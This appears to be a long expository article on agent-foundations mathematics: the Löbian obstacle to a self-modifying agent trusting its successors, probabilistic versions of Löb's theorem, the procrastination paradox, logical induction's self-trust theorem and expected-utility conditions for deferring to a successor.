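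The effect occurs in programs that could actually run. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Critch's program FairBot reads its opponent's source code and searches for a proof of at most k characters that the opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and otherwise defects.

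Two FairBots cooperate when k is large, although one would expect both searches to fail because each program seems to be waiting for the other. Critch put this case to dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, and none reached the right answer by a valid argument. A short proof that the programs cooperate would make them cooperate, so T can prove the general statement that Critch's theorem requires, and the theorem then guarantees the cooperation. In the register task, a proof cannot make its conclusion true, because no proof can change the sum of 1 and 1, so an agent that trusted all its short proofs in the same general way would approve pairs that lose $1,000.

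### High credence in place of proof

*Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, by Christiano and colleagues, presents a theorem about self-knowledge. When MIRI announced the theorem, its researchers had not worked out whether it helped with the Löbian obstacle. Stuart Armstrong took up the question in 2013, asking what happens to Löb's theorem if "T proves S" becomes "the agent has high credence in S".

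Let B(a, S) stand for P('S') ≥ 1 − a, so that B(0.1, S) means "the agent's credence in S is at least 90%". A probabilistic Löb's theorem would state that if T proves B(a, S) → S, then T proves S. Armstrong replaced the three facts behind Löb's proof with these conditions, in which c and m can be any positive numbers, however small:

1. If T proves A, then T proves B(c, A).
2. T proves B(a, A) → B(c, B(a + m, A)).
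3. T proves that B(a + b, R) follows from B(a, A → R) and B(b, A).

Condition 1 makes the agent all but certain of whatever T proves. Under condition 2, an agent whose credence in A is at least 96% is all but certain that this credence is at least 95%, or even at least 95.9%. Condition 2 includes the margin m because, as with the reflection principle, the agent knows its own credences only approximately. Under condition 3, the agent's doubts about two beliefs add up when it combines them.

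Suppose now that T proves B(0.1, S) → S. Let L be a sentence that T proves equivalent to "B(0.05, L) → S". L means "if the agent's credence in this sentence is at least 95%, then S". With a margin of 0.01, Löb's argument begins by supposing that the agent's credence in L is at least 96%:

1. By condition 1, the agent is all but certain that L implies "B(0.05, L) → S".
2. By condition 3, its credence in "B(0.05, L) → S" is at least 96%, minus a tiny amount.
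3. By condition 2, it is all but certain of B(0.05, L).
4. By condition 3, its credence in S is at least 96%, minus a slightly larger tiny amount.
5. This is above 90%, so S follows from the assumption.

T has now proved that if the agent's credence in L is at least 96%, then S holds. Proving L requires the same result for 95%, but the argument does not cover credences from 95% up to 96%. If the two thresholds were equal, T would prove L, the agent would be almost certain of L, and S would follow as in the classical proof. A smaller margin narrows the gap between the thresholds, but only a margin of zero would close it.

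The losses in condition 3 are harmless by comparison, because the argument starts from thresholds high enough to absorb them. Critch's proof still works because nothing in it corresponds to the margin. A proof has a definite number of characters, so T can prove that a proof of at most g(k) characters exists without loosening the limit. Proving this takes extra length, which f(k) allows for.

### A counterexample from a contradiction

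Armstrong gave a counterexample to the theorem, so no other proof can replace the argument that failed. The counterexample needs one further assumption, that T proves P('S') + P('not S') = 1 for every sentence S.

Let F be "1 and 1 sum to 8 and have the product 12". T refutes F, so by condition 1 it proves that the agent's credence in "not F" is at least 99%. The two credences add up to 1, so T also proves that the agent's credence in F is at most 1%. T therefore proves that B(0.1, F) is false. A false statement implies everything, so T proves B(0.1, F) → F. If the probabilistic Löb's theorem were true, T would have to prove F, which it refutes. The same argument works for any threshold above zero.

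A proof-based predecessor could not prove this kind of implication, because PA cannot prove its own consistency. The probabilistic predecessor instead assumes that its copy's credences in F and "not F" add up to 1. High credence in one therefore excludes high credence in the other, without a proof of consistency.

The counterexample also shows that the margin in condition 2 is unavoidable. Without it, Löb's argument would apply and T would prove F. So no coherent system can satisfy condition 2 with a margin of zero and also prove that its probabilities for a statement and its negation add up to 1. T can prove the condition for a margin of 0.01, and separately for 0.0001, but it must not prove it for all positive margins at once, because a difference smaller than every positive number is zero, which would restore exact self-knowledge.

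The implication about F is of little use to a predecessor. T proves it only because T has already refuted F, so the predecessor is "trusting" its successor about a belief it knows the successor will not hold. Let S be an unsettled statement, such as "this line of successors never loses $1,000". Armstrong's argument does not give the predecessor a proof that if its successor's credence in S is at least 90%, then S is true. Such a proof would be strange, since about one in ten of the things a good reasoner believes at 90% are false. The predecessor needs a reason to give S a credence of about 0.9 when it learns that its successor does.

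Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Armstrong with observing that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to probabilistic agents, but note that he did not derive a positive tiling result from this. They sketch such results for agents that maximise expected utility, and *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* later weakened one of their assumptions.

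### Beliefs just above zero, and sentences about their own probability

Armstrong left open the case of the implication P('A') > 0 → A. T can prove that the agent's credence in F is below any given positive number, but his conditions do not let it prove that the credence is exactly 0, so the counterexample does not cover this implication. Perhaps A is true whenever T proves this implication, in which case this much of Löb's theorem would survive.

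He did not think this mattered much. P matches the agent's actual credences only approximately, so P('A') > 0 holds for almost any sentence, and a system that can derive A from it is already close to proving A. The case also matters little for a handover, because no sensible predecessor would risk $1,000 on a claim just because its successor's credence in it was above zero.

Löb's theorem also settles some questions that probabilistic logic leaves open. In classical logic, it implies that Henkin's sentences are provable. The probabilistic counterpart is a sentence H that T proves equivalent to "P('H') > 0.9". The reflection principle does not determine the agent's credence in H, which can be 0, 1 or exactly 0.9.

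The blogger qmaurmann tried to settle such cases with a probabilistic Löb's theorem, and *Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic* (2014) explains why the attempt failed. Let L now be equivalent to "if P('L') > 0, then P('Santa Claus exists') = 1". Suppose the agent's credence in L is above zero. By the reflection principle, the agent is certain that P('L') > 0. Since L and "P('L') > 0" together imply that P('Santa Claus exists') = 1, the agent gives that conclusion some credence. The reflection principle also works in reverse, so the agent's actual credence in Santa Claus must be 1.

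This shows that L correctly describes the agent's credences, because either its credence in L is 0 or its credence in Santa Claus is 1. In a proof-based system the next step would be to conclude L, and with it Santa Claus. The probabilistic agent cannot take that step, because it would have to recognise a credence of exactly 0 or exactly 1, and it knows its credences only to within a margin. If it is not certain of Santa Claus, its credence in L is 0, even though L describes its credences correctly. Changing the thresholds does not make the argument work, because the condition on L would have to be a strict inequality at one step and include its endpoint at another.

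An agent therefore avoids the Löbian obstacle but holds a few false beliefs about itself. It also loses a useful consequence of Löb's theorem, the kind of cooperation that FairBot achieves. According to *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?*, the failure of the theorem seemed to end hopes of a probabilistic version of that cooperation. The post instead uses a lemma by James Payor: if T proves □(□x → x) → x, then T proves x. If x is "both players cooperate", a player can cooperate once it has a proof that a proof of mutual cooperation would lead to mutual cooperation. The post proves a version of the lemma for probabilities, but its author was not yet satisfied that the assumptions were reasonable.

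### Too much trust

An agent that escapes the Löbian obstacle may trust its successors too much. In the procrastination paradox, for example, each agent trusts its successor to press a button, so none ever presses it. Fallenstein found that the paradox also occurs in Christiano and colleagues' probabilistic logic.

A related model with "reflective oracles" shows how. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers whether the probability that a program will output 1 is above or below a given threshold, even if the program itself consults the oracle. When the probability exactly equals the threshold, the oracle may answer at random, which lets it avoid paradoxes like that of W.

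Number the agents 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each agent must press the button unless it is certain that a later agent will, in which case it may press or wait. Let q(n) be the probability that agent n or a later agent presses. Any press that counts towards q(n + 1) also counts towards q(n), so if q(n) were below 1, q(n + 1) would be too. Agent n would then have to press, which would make q(n) equal to 1, a contradiction. So q(n) is 1 for every n, which means every agent is certain that a later one will press and is free to wait. The model therefore has a consistent solution in which no agent ever presses and each agent's confidence rests only on the next agent's confidence.

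An agent that never reached certainty would press under this rule, but only because the rule requires certainty. If each agent instead presses only when its credence in a later press is below 99%, all the agents can have a credence of 99% and wait forever, because q(n) = q(n + 1) = 0.99 is also a consistent solution. Accepting a small chance of error does not prevent the paradox if the agents' credences can support one another in this way.

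The paradox arises only with an endless line of agents. With a deadline, the last agent has no successor to rely on and must press, or else the agents before it can work out that nobody will. A goal that is worth less the later it is achieved also helps. If a press is worth $20 now and 1% less each turn, waiting can bring at most $19.80, so the first agent presses at once. Fallenstein suggested restricting agents to goals of roughly this kind, in which actions far enough in the future make little difference. That would be a substantive restriction, because it would exclude an agent that cares equally about civilisation surviving each century, however distant.

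Some researchers are not very worried about a problem that arises only over infinite time, since many systems of reasoning break down there. Defenders answer that even in the infinite case, people see immediately that the only way to get the button pressed is to press it, so a formal theory that permits endless waiting misses something about how people reason.

### Does the obstacle matter to real agents?

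Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wrote that they did not expect the Löbian obstacle to block the development of AI. The dispute is about whether the obstacle reveals a safety-relevant gap in the theory of reasoning. In a 2013 discussion, published in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt disagreed that reflection was "well-acknowledged to be an important problem in AI".

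Critics had two main examples. People predict their own future behaviour reasonably well without running into Löb's theorem, and it is unclear why an AI should be different. Programmers also have tools that prove facts about other programs, although no method can do this for every program. Such a tool might check that a program never reads memory it has not been given, and return a proof that the program passes, a counterexample showing that it fails, or an inconclusive result. A self-modifying agent that gets an inconclusive result can try a different modification, and it can choose modifications that are easy to check. For example, it can group the states of the world into finitely many classes and verify a simplified model that includes every possible transition between them.

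The success of program analysis does not remove the obstacle, which arises even when a program is fully understood. The predecessor in the register task understands its successor's code perfectly, but still cannot infer that a statement is true from the fact that the successor has proved it. An analyser can check its own code for memory errors without that inference, but would need it to certify that everything it certifies is true. The critics' proposal still has some merit, since an agent could avoid general claims about soundness and adopt only changes with properties it can check directly. It would then be limited to successors whose good behaviour does not depend on their reasoning being right.

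The human example is harder to dismiss. One of MIRI's defenders replied with a thought experiment about a person running as software who tries to become superintelligent through a billion small changes to their own mind, while keeping their values. If each change had a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting those values, about a thousand changes would do so. The defender thought that only formal proof, not ordinary judgement, could provide the necessary confidence for most of these changes. This casts doubt on ordinary judgement without giving any reason to think that anyone could find the proofs.

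The critics' view later gained support when Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, asked twelve reviewers to assess three MIRI papers. One reviewer thought that reflection was probably not a problem for probabilistic reasoners that judge their own reliability from the kinds of evidence people use. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, agreed with most of this. He expected that principled probabilistic reasoning would avoid the same difficulties, and noted that people mostly manage to trust themselves.

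Soares still defended the research. He argued that logic was the best available tool for stating claims such as "this program outputs 7", and that MIRI was using it to study how any reasoner with limited powers of deduction should think about programs, including itself. One reviewer expected real agents to rely on rules of thumb. Soares replied that a rule of thumb probably will not work if it approximates a method that does not work. The same reviewer suggested letting agents trust their successors to some large finite depth, as in the countdown from T₇. Soares accepted that this helps in a sense, but he saw the countdown as a symptom and wanted to understand its cause.

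By 2016, Soares and Open Philanthropy's advisers largely agreed that the Löbian obstacle was unlikely to stop a practical AI system. According to Soares, they still disagreed because he was more pessimistic than the advisers about making a smarter-than-human system safe without a principled understanding of how it reasons, and more optimistic that basic research could influence which kind of system people build first.

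## Does a logical inductor trust its later beliefs?

Logical induction gives a predecessor a reason to adopt its successor's credences in one case, where the successor is the same reasoning program after more days of computation. Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues at MIRI presented the method in *Logical Induction*. Their algorithm assigns a credence to every sentence of a formal language and revises these credences each day as new theorems arrive. Unlike Christiano and colleagues' idealised reasoner, a logical inductor is an ordinary program, though far too slow to be practical, and it can be unsure about a digit of π until someone computes it.

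### Sentences as shares

A reasoner's credences can be modeled as prices in a market with one kind of share for each sentence. A share of S is worth $1 if S is true and nothing if S is false. The reasoner's credence in S on day n is the price, c(n, S), at which it must both buy and sell. For example, if its credence is 0.6, it must trade shares of S at 60 cents.

The market gets its information about what is true from a list of theorems that grows every day. In the standard example, the list on day n contains every theorem of PA with a proof of at most n characters.

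The other participants are traders. A trader is a program that outputs its orders for day n within a number of steps polynomial in n, such as n³. An order can depend on all the prices so far, including that day's, but only continuously, so a tiny change in a price makes only a tiny change in the number of shares the trader buys or sells.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. Once the theorem is on the list, every share is worth $1. From then on the trader gains 50 cents a day without limit, and its risk never exceeds what it spent before then. A trader can also gain when it isn't settled which sentences are true. If it pays $5 for ten shares of S at 20 cents and ten shares of R at 30 cents, and "S or R" is later added to the list, its holdings are worth at least $10, even if PA never settles either sentence on its own.

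In the general definition, a trader's holdings have a value under each assignment of true and false that fits the list so far and the ordinary rules for "and", "or" and "not". A trader exploits the market if its net worth is bounded below but not above across all days and all such assignments. The logical induction criterion is that no trader exploits the market, and a logical inductor is a sequence of prices that meets this criterion.

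The criterion weakens an old test of rationality, which a reasoner fails if a bookmaker can offer it bets that it will accept and is bound to lose. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, explains that this test is too strict for a reasoner that does not know all the consequences of its beliefs. A bookmaker who knows one more theorem than the reasoner can always win some money. A reasoner fails the new criterion only if a bookmaker with limited computing time can win unlimited money from it while risking a limited amount.

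This is enough to make every price settle. If the price of a sentence kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. The settled prices are also coherent, by similar arguments, but on any one day the prices of a sentence and its negation need not add up to $1.

### Distant digits of π

Let Dₙ be the sentence "the Ack(n, n)th digit of π is a 7", where Ack is the Ackermann function. This function grows so fast that the observable universe doesn't contain enough matter to write out Ack(4, 4) in full. A trader can easily name Dₙ, because the sentence is short, but cannot work out whether it is true.

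If no efficient method predicts these digits better than guesswork, the price of Dₙ on day n tends to 10 cents. Suppose the price were 8 cents infinitely often. A trader could buy repeatedly at that price, holding no more than one unsettled share at a time to limit its risk. About one share in ten would pay $1, so the trader would gain 2 cents a share on average. If the price were 12 cents infinitely often, a trader could profit by selling.

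The "if" was an unproven assumption when Yuan wrote. Mathematicians had not proved even that the ten digits occur equally often in π in the long run. The example also needs very remote digits, because a trader has time on day n to compute the nth digit. The day-n price of "digit n of π is a 7" therefore approaches $1 when the sentence is true and $0 when it is false. A lasting credence of 10% thus shows that efficient methods cannot answer the question, not merely that the list of theorems has yet to answer it.

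### How the algorithm finds its prices

The algorithm in *Logical Induction* simulates the traders and picks prices at which they can gain almost nothing. On day n it takes these steps:

1. It adds trader number n to the ones it already simulates. The traders come from a list that pairs every program with every polynomial time limit, so each possible trader appears somewhere. A program that overruns its limit places no orders that day.
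2. It makes copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on. It scales down a copy's orders whenever they could take its losses past its budget.
3. It merges all the copies into one large trader, the trading firm. The copy of trader k with a budget of b dollars has weight 1/2ᵏ⁺ᵇ in the firm.
4. It searches for prices at which the firm's orders gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars, whichever sentences turn out to be true.

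Such prices exist by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which states that every continuous map from a finite-dimensional cube into itself leaves some point unmoved. The firm trades only finitely many sentences on a given day, so the possible prices form such a cube. The map raises the price of each sentence by the number of shares the firm would buy at the current prices, or lowers it by the number the firm would sell, while keeping every price between $0 and $1. At a fixed point, any sentence the firm still wants to buy already costs $1 and any sentence it still wants to sell already costs $0, so neither trade can make money. The algorithm then tries lists of rational prices one by one until it finds one close enough to a fixed point.

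This works for sentences about the market itself because traders' orders must vary continuously with prices. Let Wₙ be a dated version of W, equivalent to "c(n, Wₙ) < 0.3". If a trader could buy one share whenever the price is below 30 cents and sell one otherwise, it would trade at every price. A continuous trader's orders have to shrink gradually as the price approaches 30 cents. For example, it might buy 100 × (0.3 − price) shares when the price is within a cent of 30 cents, with a negative number meaning a sale. It doesn't trade at exactly 30 cents, so the market can settle there.

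The firm's total gain stays below $1, because the sum 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... never exceeds 1. If some trader exploited these prices, one of its budgeted copies would exploit them too, and the firm receives a fixed fraction of that copy's gains. The weights are small enough that the other copies together lose the firm at most $2, so the firm's gains would grow without limit, which contradicts the $1 bound.

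### Knowledge of its own prices

PA can describe any program, including the one that sets the prices, so the market has prices for sentences about its own prices. Take any efficiently written list of sentences S₁, S₂, ..., two fixed numbers a and b, and margins δₙ that shrink to zero. *Logical Induction* proves that there are errors εₙ, also shrinking to zero, such that on every day n:

- if c(n, Sₙ) lies between a + δₙ and b − δₙ, the price of "a < c(n, Sₙ) < b" is above 1 − εₙ, and
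- if c(n, Sₙ) lies outside the range from a − δₙ to b + δₙ, that price is below εₙ.

The probabilistic reflection principle requires certainty, but a logical inductor only approaches it, and on any given day it may fail to recognise that one of its probabilities lies in a narrow interval.

The price of Wₙ on day n tends to 30 cents. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2016), the prices of such sentences hover around the threshold so irregularly that no polynomial-time method can determine whether a given price is slightly above or below it. If the price of Wₙ looked more than 30% likely to be below the threshold, traders would buy Wₙ and push the price up.

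### Belief in consistency, up to a point

PA cannot prove its own consistency, but a logical inductor over PA comes to believe every bounded version of the claim. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the day-n price of "PA has no proof of a contradiction with f(n) or fewer symbols" tends to $1.

PA can prove each of these sentences by a finite check, but the check may take far longer than n days. The sentences are still quick to write because they name f(n) without computing it. A trader can therefore buy a share whenever the price is below 99 cents, wait for the proof to reach the list, collect the dollar and buy again. The trader would profit forever unless the price eventually stayed above 99 cents, so the later sentences are priced above 99 cents long before their proofs reach the list.

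The same holds for any other consistent theory whose axioms a program can list, including stronger ones. An inductor over PA comes to expect that ZFC will yield no contradiction within f(n) symbols, whereas the proof-based agents could approve only weaker theories. The crude rule "assume that a theory is consistent until someone finds a contradiction" would do as well on consistent theories, but it would keep trusting an inconsistent theory until someone found the contradiction. If a program can efficiently list a sequence of inconsistent theories, a logical inductor learns to distrust the nth theory by day n, even when the shortest proof of a contradiction in that theory is enormously long.

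The price of the unrestricted claim, "PA is consistent", does not approach $1. PA neither proves nor refutes it, and the prices of such sentences always settle strictly between $0 and $1. Suppose the price sank towards $0. A trader with $1 could buy one share at 50 cents, another at 25, another at 12.5, and so on, without ever spending more than the dollar. Since PA never refutes the sentence, each share might be worth $1, so the trader's possible net worth would grow without limit, which the criterion forbids. A trader who sells in the same pattern stops the price from rising to $1. The criterion does not require the settled price to be high.

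Suppose the register task takes place entirely inside a computer that PA can describe, and that the claim "this line of successors never loses $1,000" is true but PA cannot prove it. The inductor's credence in "no loss within f(n) steps" tends to 1 for any computable f, but its credence in "no loss ever" settles below 1. If it settles at 0.97, a predecessor that demands 98% will wait forever. Another algorithm could remove this doubt only by giving up something else. Garrabrant and colleagues note that no computable method can both have coherent limiting credences and approach certainty in every universal claim as more of the claim's instances are confirmed.

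### The self-trust theorem

Suppose a program efficiently lists an endless sequence of candidate successors for the register task, and let Sₙ be the statement that candidate n writes a winning pair. On day n the predecessor has a credence in Sₙ. By a later day f(n), such as day 2ⁿ, it will have thought about candidate n for much longer. Here f can be any deferral function, meaning that f(n) is greater than n and can be computed in time polynomial in f(n).

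The theorem needs a continuous version of the condition "the later price c(f(n), Sₙ) exceeds pₙ", where pₙ is a threshold such as 0.98. Let Iₙ be 0 if this price is at most pₙ and 1 if it is at least pₙ + δₙ, rising linearly in between. Let [Sₙ] be 1 if Sₙ is true and 0 if it is false. Let E(n, X), the market's expectation on day n of a quantity X between 0 and 1, be the average of the day-n prices of "X > 0", "X > 1/n", "X > 2/n" and so on up to "X > (n − 1)/n".

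The self-trust theorem in *Logical Induction* then states that for some errors εₙ that shrink to zero, and for every n,

E(n, [Sₙ] × Iₙ) ≥ pₙ × E(n, Iₙ) − εₙ.

The sentences Sₙ and margins δₙ must be efficient to write down, while the thresholds pₙ may also vary continuously with past prices. Dividing both sides by E(n, Iₙ) shows that the present price of Sₙ, conditional on its later price exceeding pₙ, is at least about pₙ. For example, the predecessor may be 60% sure of a candidate today, but conditional on being more than 98% sure of it on day f(n), its present credence is at least about 98%.

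To see why, suppose the theorem failed. Let Aₙ be "on day f(n), the price of Sₙ is above 98 cents". Say that on day n the price of Aₙ is 50 cents and the price of "Aₙ and Sₙ" is 40 cents, so that the market gives Sₙ a credence of only 80% on the supposition that its later self will approve the candidate. A trader can buy one share of "Aₙ and Sₙ" for 40 cents and sell 0.98 of a share of Aₙ for 49 cents, which leaves it with 9 cents in hand. On day f(n) there are two cases:

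- If Aₙ is false, both shares are worthless and the trader keeps its 9 cents.
- If Aₙ is true, the trader owes 98 cents on what it sold. Its other share is now as good as a share of Sₙ, which it can sell for more than 98 cents. It still keeps at least 9 cents.

If such mispricing happened infinitely often, the trader would gain without limit. A full proof has to replace the sharp threshold in Aₙ with the gentle one, because trades must vary continuously with prices. The trader also has to keep few trades open at once, since it can count a gain only once the list of theorems includes the price on day f(n).

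Dividing by E(n, Iₙ) is safe only if that number does not shrink towards zero. If the predecessor expects its later self to approve some kinds of candidate more and more rarely, both sides of the inequality shrink, and the predecessor can distrust the rare approvals without violating the theorem. This could matter for radical redesigns, which a careful later self would seldom approve.

The gentle threshold also lets the inductor disagree with its later self when it should. Let Vₙ be equivalent to "on day f(n), the price of Vₙ is below 50 cents". If the later price is 50 cents or more, Vₙ is false, so the inductor's present credence in Vₙ conditional on such a price tends to 0. Its credence conditional only on the later price being extremely close to 50 cents is about 0.5. Exact deference of the kind van Fraassen proposed would lead to a contradiction here.

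### Are the later prices worth trusting?

A reasoner could defer to its future opinions even if they were bad, so self-trust is only valuable alongside some evidence of accuracy. *Logical Induction* proves several accuracy results for sentences that the theory can settle. For example, if the price of Sₙ is about 80 cents on infinitely many days n, and the share of these sentences that are true converges, then it converges to about 80%.

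The share need not converge, and the guarantee is much weaker when it doesn't. Suppose the sentences come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and the sentences in each block are either all true or all false, depending on a remote digit of π. A price of 50 cents is right for each sentence. But at the end of a very long block of true sentences, nearly everything priced at 50 cents has turned out true, and after the next false block nearly everything has turned out false. Candidate successors that share code could easily come in such blocks, with one flaw common to thousands of them. The bias vanishes if there is enough time to learn how earlier cases turned out before pricing the next, so a predecessor would do better to space out its decisions.

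All these theorems assume that the underlying theory is consistent, but not that it is true. A logical inductor over PA plus the false axiom "PA is inconsistent" defers to its later prices just as fully, and becomes certain of that axiom.

### What happens to Löb's theorem

The self-trust theorem only limits how much today's prices for certain shares can differ. It does not use the soundness schema. PA never proves "if the later price of Sₙ exceeds 98 cents, then Sₙ", and the inductor does not treat a high later price as a proof. The later price is also the output of a computation that finishes, while □S is a claim about proofs of every length.

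Löb's theorem still limits how much of the soundness schema the inductor can come to believe. If PA does not prove S, then by Löb's theorem it does not prove □S → S either, and the price of a sentence that PA does not prove never settles at $1. The inductor therefore becomes certain of □S → S only where PA proves S anyway. Let F again be "1 and 1 sum to 8 and have the product 12". PA refutes F, so the price of F goes to 0. But PA cannot prove that it doesn't also prove F, so the price of "PA proves F" settles above 0, and the inductor never fully rules out that PA proves a sentence the inductor knows to be false. Its doubt fades only about proofs of F up to a computable length.

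Unlike a proof-based agent, which cannot approve its equal at all, a logical inductor defers to its later self. The Löbian difficulty remains as the inductor's doubt about its theory, which no amount of further thought removes. MIRI claimed only that the result gives "some formal backing" to the intuition that real agents can often be reasonably confident in their future reasoning.

The inductor's permanent doubt lets it take on new axioms later, because it never rules out either answer to an open question. Its credences conditional on "PA is consistent" form a logical inductor over the stronger theory that includes this sentence. The same holds for an endless sequence of axioms added one per day, provided that a program can list them efficiently and that they are consistent with PA. A line of reasoners could gain axioms this way, whereas the proof-based agents lost them. The construction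 does not settle whether a new axiom is true.

### No date for the guarantee

The theorems describe what happens as n grows, but a predecessor has to make its decision on a particular day. If someone set all of a logical inductor's prices on day 23 to zero, it would still be a logical inductor, because a finite number of bad days doesn't affect whether it meets the criterion. So if the handover is on day 23, the theorems give the predecessor no guarantee about that day's prices.

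The predecessor also cannot compute how long to wait. Suppose a program could compute, for every theorem and every margin, a day after which the theorem's price stays within that margin of $1. We could then decide whether PA proves any given sentence by searching both for a proof and for a price that falls outside some margin after the day computed for it. One of the two searches would always succeed, but no method can decide what PA proves.

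The algorithm's bookkeeping does yield a bound on total mispricing, but the bound is extremely large. The firm gains less than $1, and the other copies lose at most $2 of its money, so the copy of trader k with a budget of b dollars can gain at most 3 × 2ᵏ⁺ᵇ dollars. If the trader that profits from failures of self-trust is 100th on the list and needs a budget of $1, its gains could reach about 8 × 10³⁰ dollars. At a gain of 9 cents per failure, the market could fail to trust its later self more than 10³¹ times before this bound ruled out another failure. The real number might be far smaller, but the proof does not show that, so a predecessor that relies on these theorems cannot quantify its residual risk.

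### The same program, only later

In the self-trust theorem, the same program produces today's prices and the prices on day f(n). A self-modifying agent needs to know whether to trust a successor with different code. The theorem does not cover that case, even when the successor is a second logical inductor that lists the traders in another order.

An inductor can learn to rely on a different reasoner only from that reasoner's record. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who checked enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims to start trusting the rest. If a program efficiently generates sentences that are all theorems, the inductor comes to believe each new one as it appears, without waiting for a proof or inspecting how the program works. A newly designed successor has no such record, and a good record on easy questions would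 not show how it will handle hard ones.

Under Yuan's post, other mathematicians doubted that the method captures the analogies and hunches that guide human research. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, one of Garrabrant's co-authors, replied that if some polynomial-time procedure produces those hunches, then some trader uses it, and the prices must become at least as accurate as the hunches. The same reasoning suggests a further difficulty with a redesigned successor. If the successor's thinking fits within the traders' time limits, the predecessor's own credences will eventually be as good, so a handover gains little accuracy in the long run. Otherwise, the predecessor must again judge the successor by its record.

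### Cost, and the missing step to action

Garrabrant and colleagues do not intend logical inductors for practical use. For every list of prices it tries, their algorithm checks all the ways the traded sentences could be true or false. With 100 sentences, that is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, checks per list. Tighter limits on the traders, such as n² steps on day n, would make the algorithm faster, but its prices would reflect fewer patterns. Garrabrant and colleagues compare logical inductors to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which no computer can carry out but which has influenced practical methods that combine many predictors and give more weight to the accurate ones.

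Even a fast logical inductor would only produce credences. It does not choose actions or which questions to think about. In the register task, it might assign 99% credence to "this candidate writes a winning pair", but the predecessor also has to compare the outcomes of handing over control and leaving the registers alone. To do that, the predecessor needs a decision rule, which the self-trust theorem doesn't provide.

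## When does an expected-utility maximiser accept a successor?

An expected-utility maximiser picks the option with the highest average utility, weighting each possible outcome by its credence in that outcome. It treats handing over to a successor as one of these options, so it needs an estimate of how much utility the successor will achieve, but not a proof that the successor's conclusions are true.

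### The break-even risk

Suppose that the successor in the register task is sure to write some pair of numbers, and let p be the predecessor's credence that the pair loses. The handover is then worth

20 × (1 − p) − 1,000 × p = 20 − 1,020 × p dollars,

while leaving the registers alone is worth $0. The predecessor should hand over if p is below 20/1,020, or about 2%. At a risk of 1% the handover is worth $9.80, and at 3% it is worth minus $10.60.

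This limit depends on the alternatives. A predecessor that could earn $19 on average without help should accept a risk of at most 1/1,020, or about 0.1%. If the successor may also leave the registers alone, it needs more than 50 wins for every loss, so one that wins only 30% of the time may lose at most 0.6% of the time. If a losing pair cost $1 million instead of $1,000, the limit would be about 1 in 50,000. An expected-utility maximiser therefore has no fixed tolerance for error, such as 5%, because the risk it should accept depends on the stakes of each decision.

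The arithmetic is easy once the predecessor has a value for p. Under the Vingean principle, the predecessor has to find that value without knowing which pair the successor will write, so it must rely on general facts about how the successor chooses.

### A successor can expect more than it earns

One such fact might be "my successor acts only when it expects more than $20". Suppose the predecessor can already collect $20 by writing 2 and 6, so it wants a successor only if the successor will earn more. The successor's rule seems to guarantee that it will.

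Yudkowsky and Herreshoff used a coin example to show that a successor can follow its expected-utility rule and still earn less than its predecessor could have had for certain. The coin decides whether a bet pays $50 or $10. The successor cannot see the coin, so it values the bet at $30 and accepts whenever the bet is offered. But the other party offers it only when it will pay $10. The successor therefore earns $10 each time, when the predecessor could have had a certain $20.

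The $30 figure is correct as an average over all flips, but the successor mistakenly ignores what the proposal reveals about the coin. A predecessor that knows how the proposals come about will value each accepted bet at $10, even though it knows that the successor values the bet at $30. A proof-based predecessor had trouble inferring S from "my successor has proved S". An expected-utility maximiser similarly needs some reason to infer "I expect more than $20" from "my successor expects more than $20".

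### When to let another agent decide

Philosophers have studied the same step as a question about deferring to experts. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) proposes that deferring to someone means preferring to use their credences instead of your own for any decision. It compares this to granting a power of attorney.

Their formal version starts with a finite set of possible worlds. Each option has a fixed payoff in each world, and the successor's credences may differ from world to world. The successor always picks an option with the highest expected payoff by its own credences. The predecessor "values" the successor if, whatever the set of options, it expects the successor's pick to earn at least as much as any option the predecessor could choose now.

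Dorst and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to a condition they call total trust. Write E for the predecessor's expectation. For every quantity X and every number t, total trust requires that

E(X, given that the successor's estimate of X is at least t) ≥ t.

The coin case violates this. Let X be the payoff from accepting any bet on offer, or taking the safe $20 if there is none. The successor's estimate of X reaches $30 exactly when someone proposes the bet, and the predecessor's estimate is then $10.

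Total trust is enough when there are only two options. Suppose the successor can either write one particular pair or leave the registers alone, and let X be the payoff from writing. The successor writes if its estimate of X is above $0. By total trust, the predecessor's expected value of X in those cases is at least $0, so it has no objection to writing. Total trust applied to −X shows that when the successor's estimate is below $0, the predecessor's expected value of X is at most $0, so it has no objection to leaving the registers alone.

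Total trust is also necessary. Suppose the predecessor expects only $10 from X when the successor's estimate of X is at least $30. If the successor can choose between X and a sure payment just under $30, it will take X whenever its estimate reaches $30, but in those cases the predecessor would much rather have the payment. Any other failure of total trust similarly yields a decision that the predecessor would refuse to hand over.

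The predecessor must trust the successor's estimates of quantities, not just its credences in propositions. Dorst had earlier conjectured that trusting an expert's credences in propositions, including conditional ones, would be enough. Computational methods produced a counterexample with three worlds, in which an option gains $29, loses $3 or loses $13. The predecessor's credences in these worlds are 17%, 56% and 27%, so it expects to lose 26 cents. The successor has one of three possible sets of credences, and under each it expects to gain at least 30 cents, so it always takes the option. Yet the predecessor trusts the successor's credence in every single proposition, conditional or not, at every threshold. A predecessor that checks its successor's credences one proposition at a time could therefore fail to notice that the successor will take an option the predecessor expects to lose money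 on.

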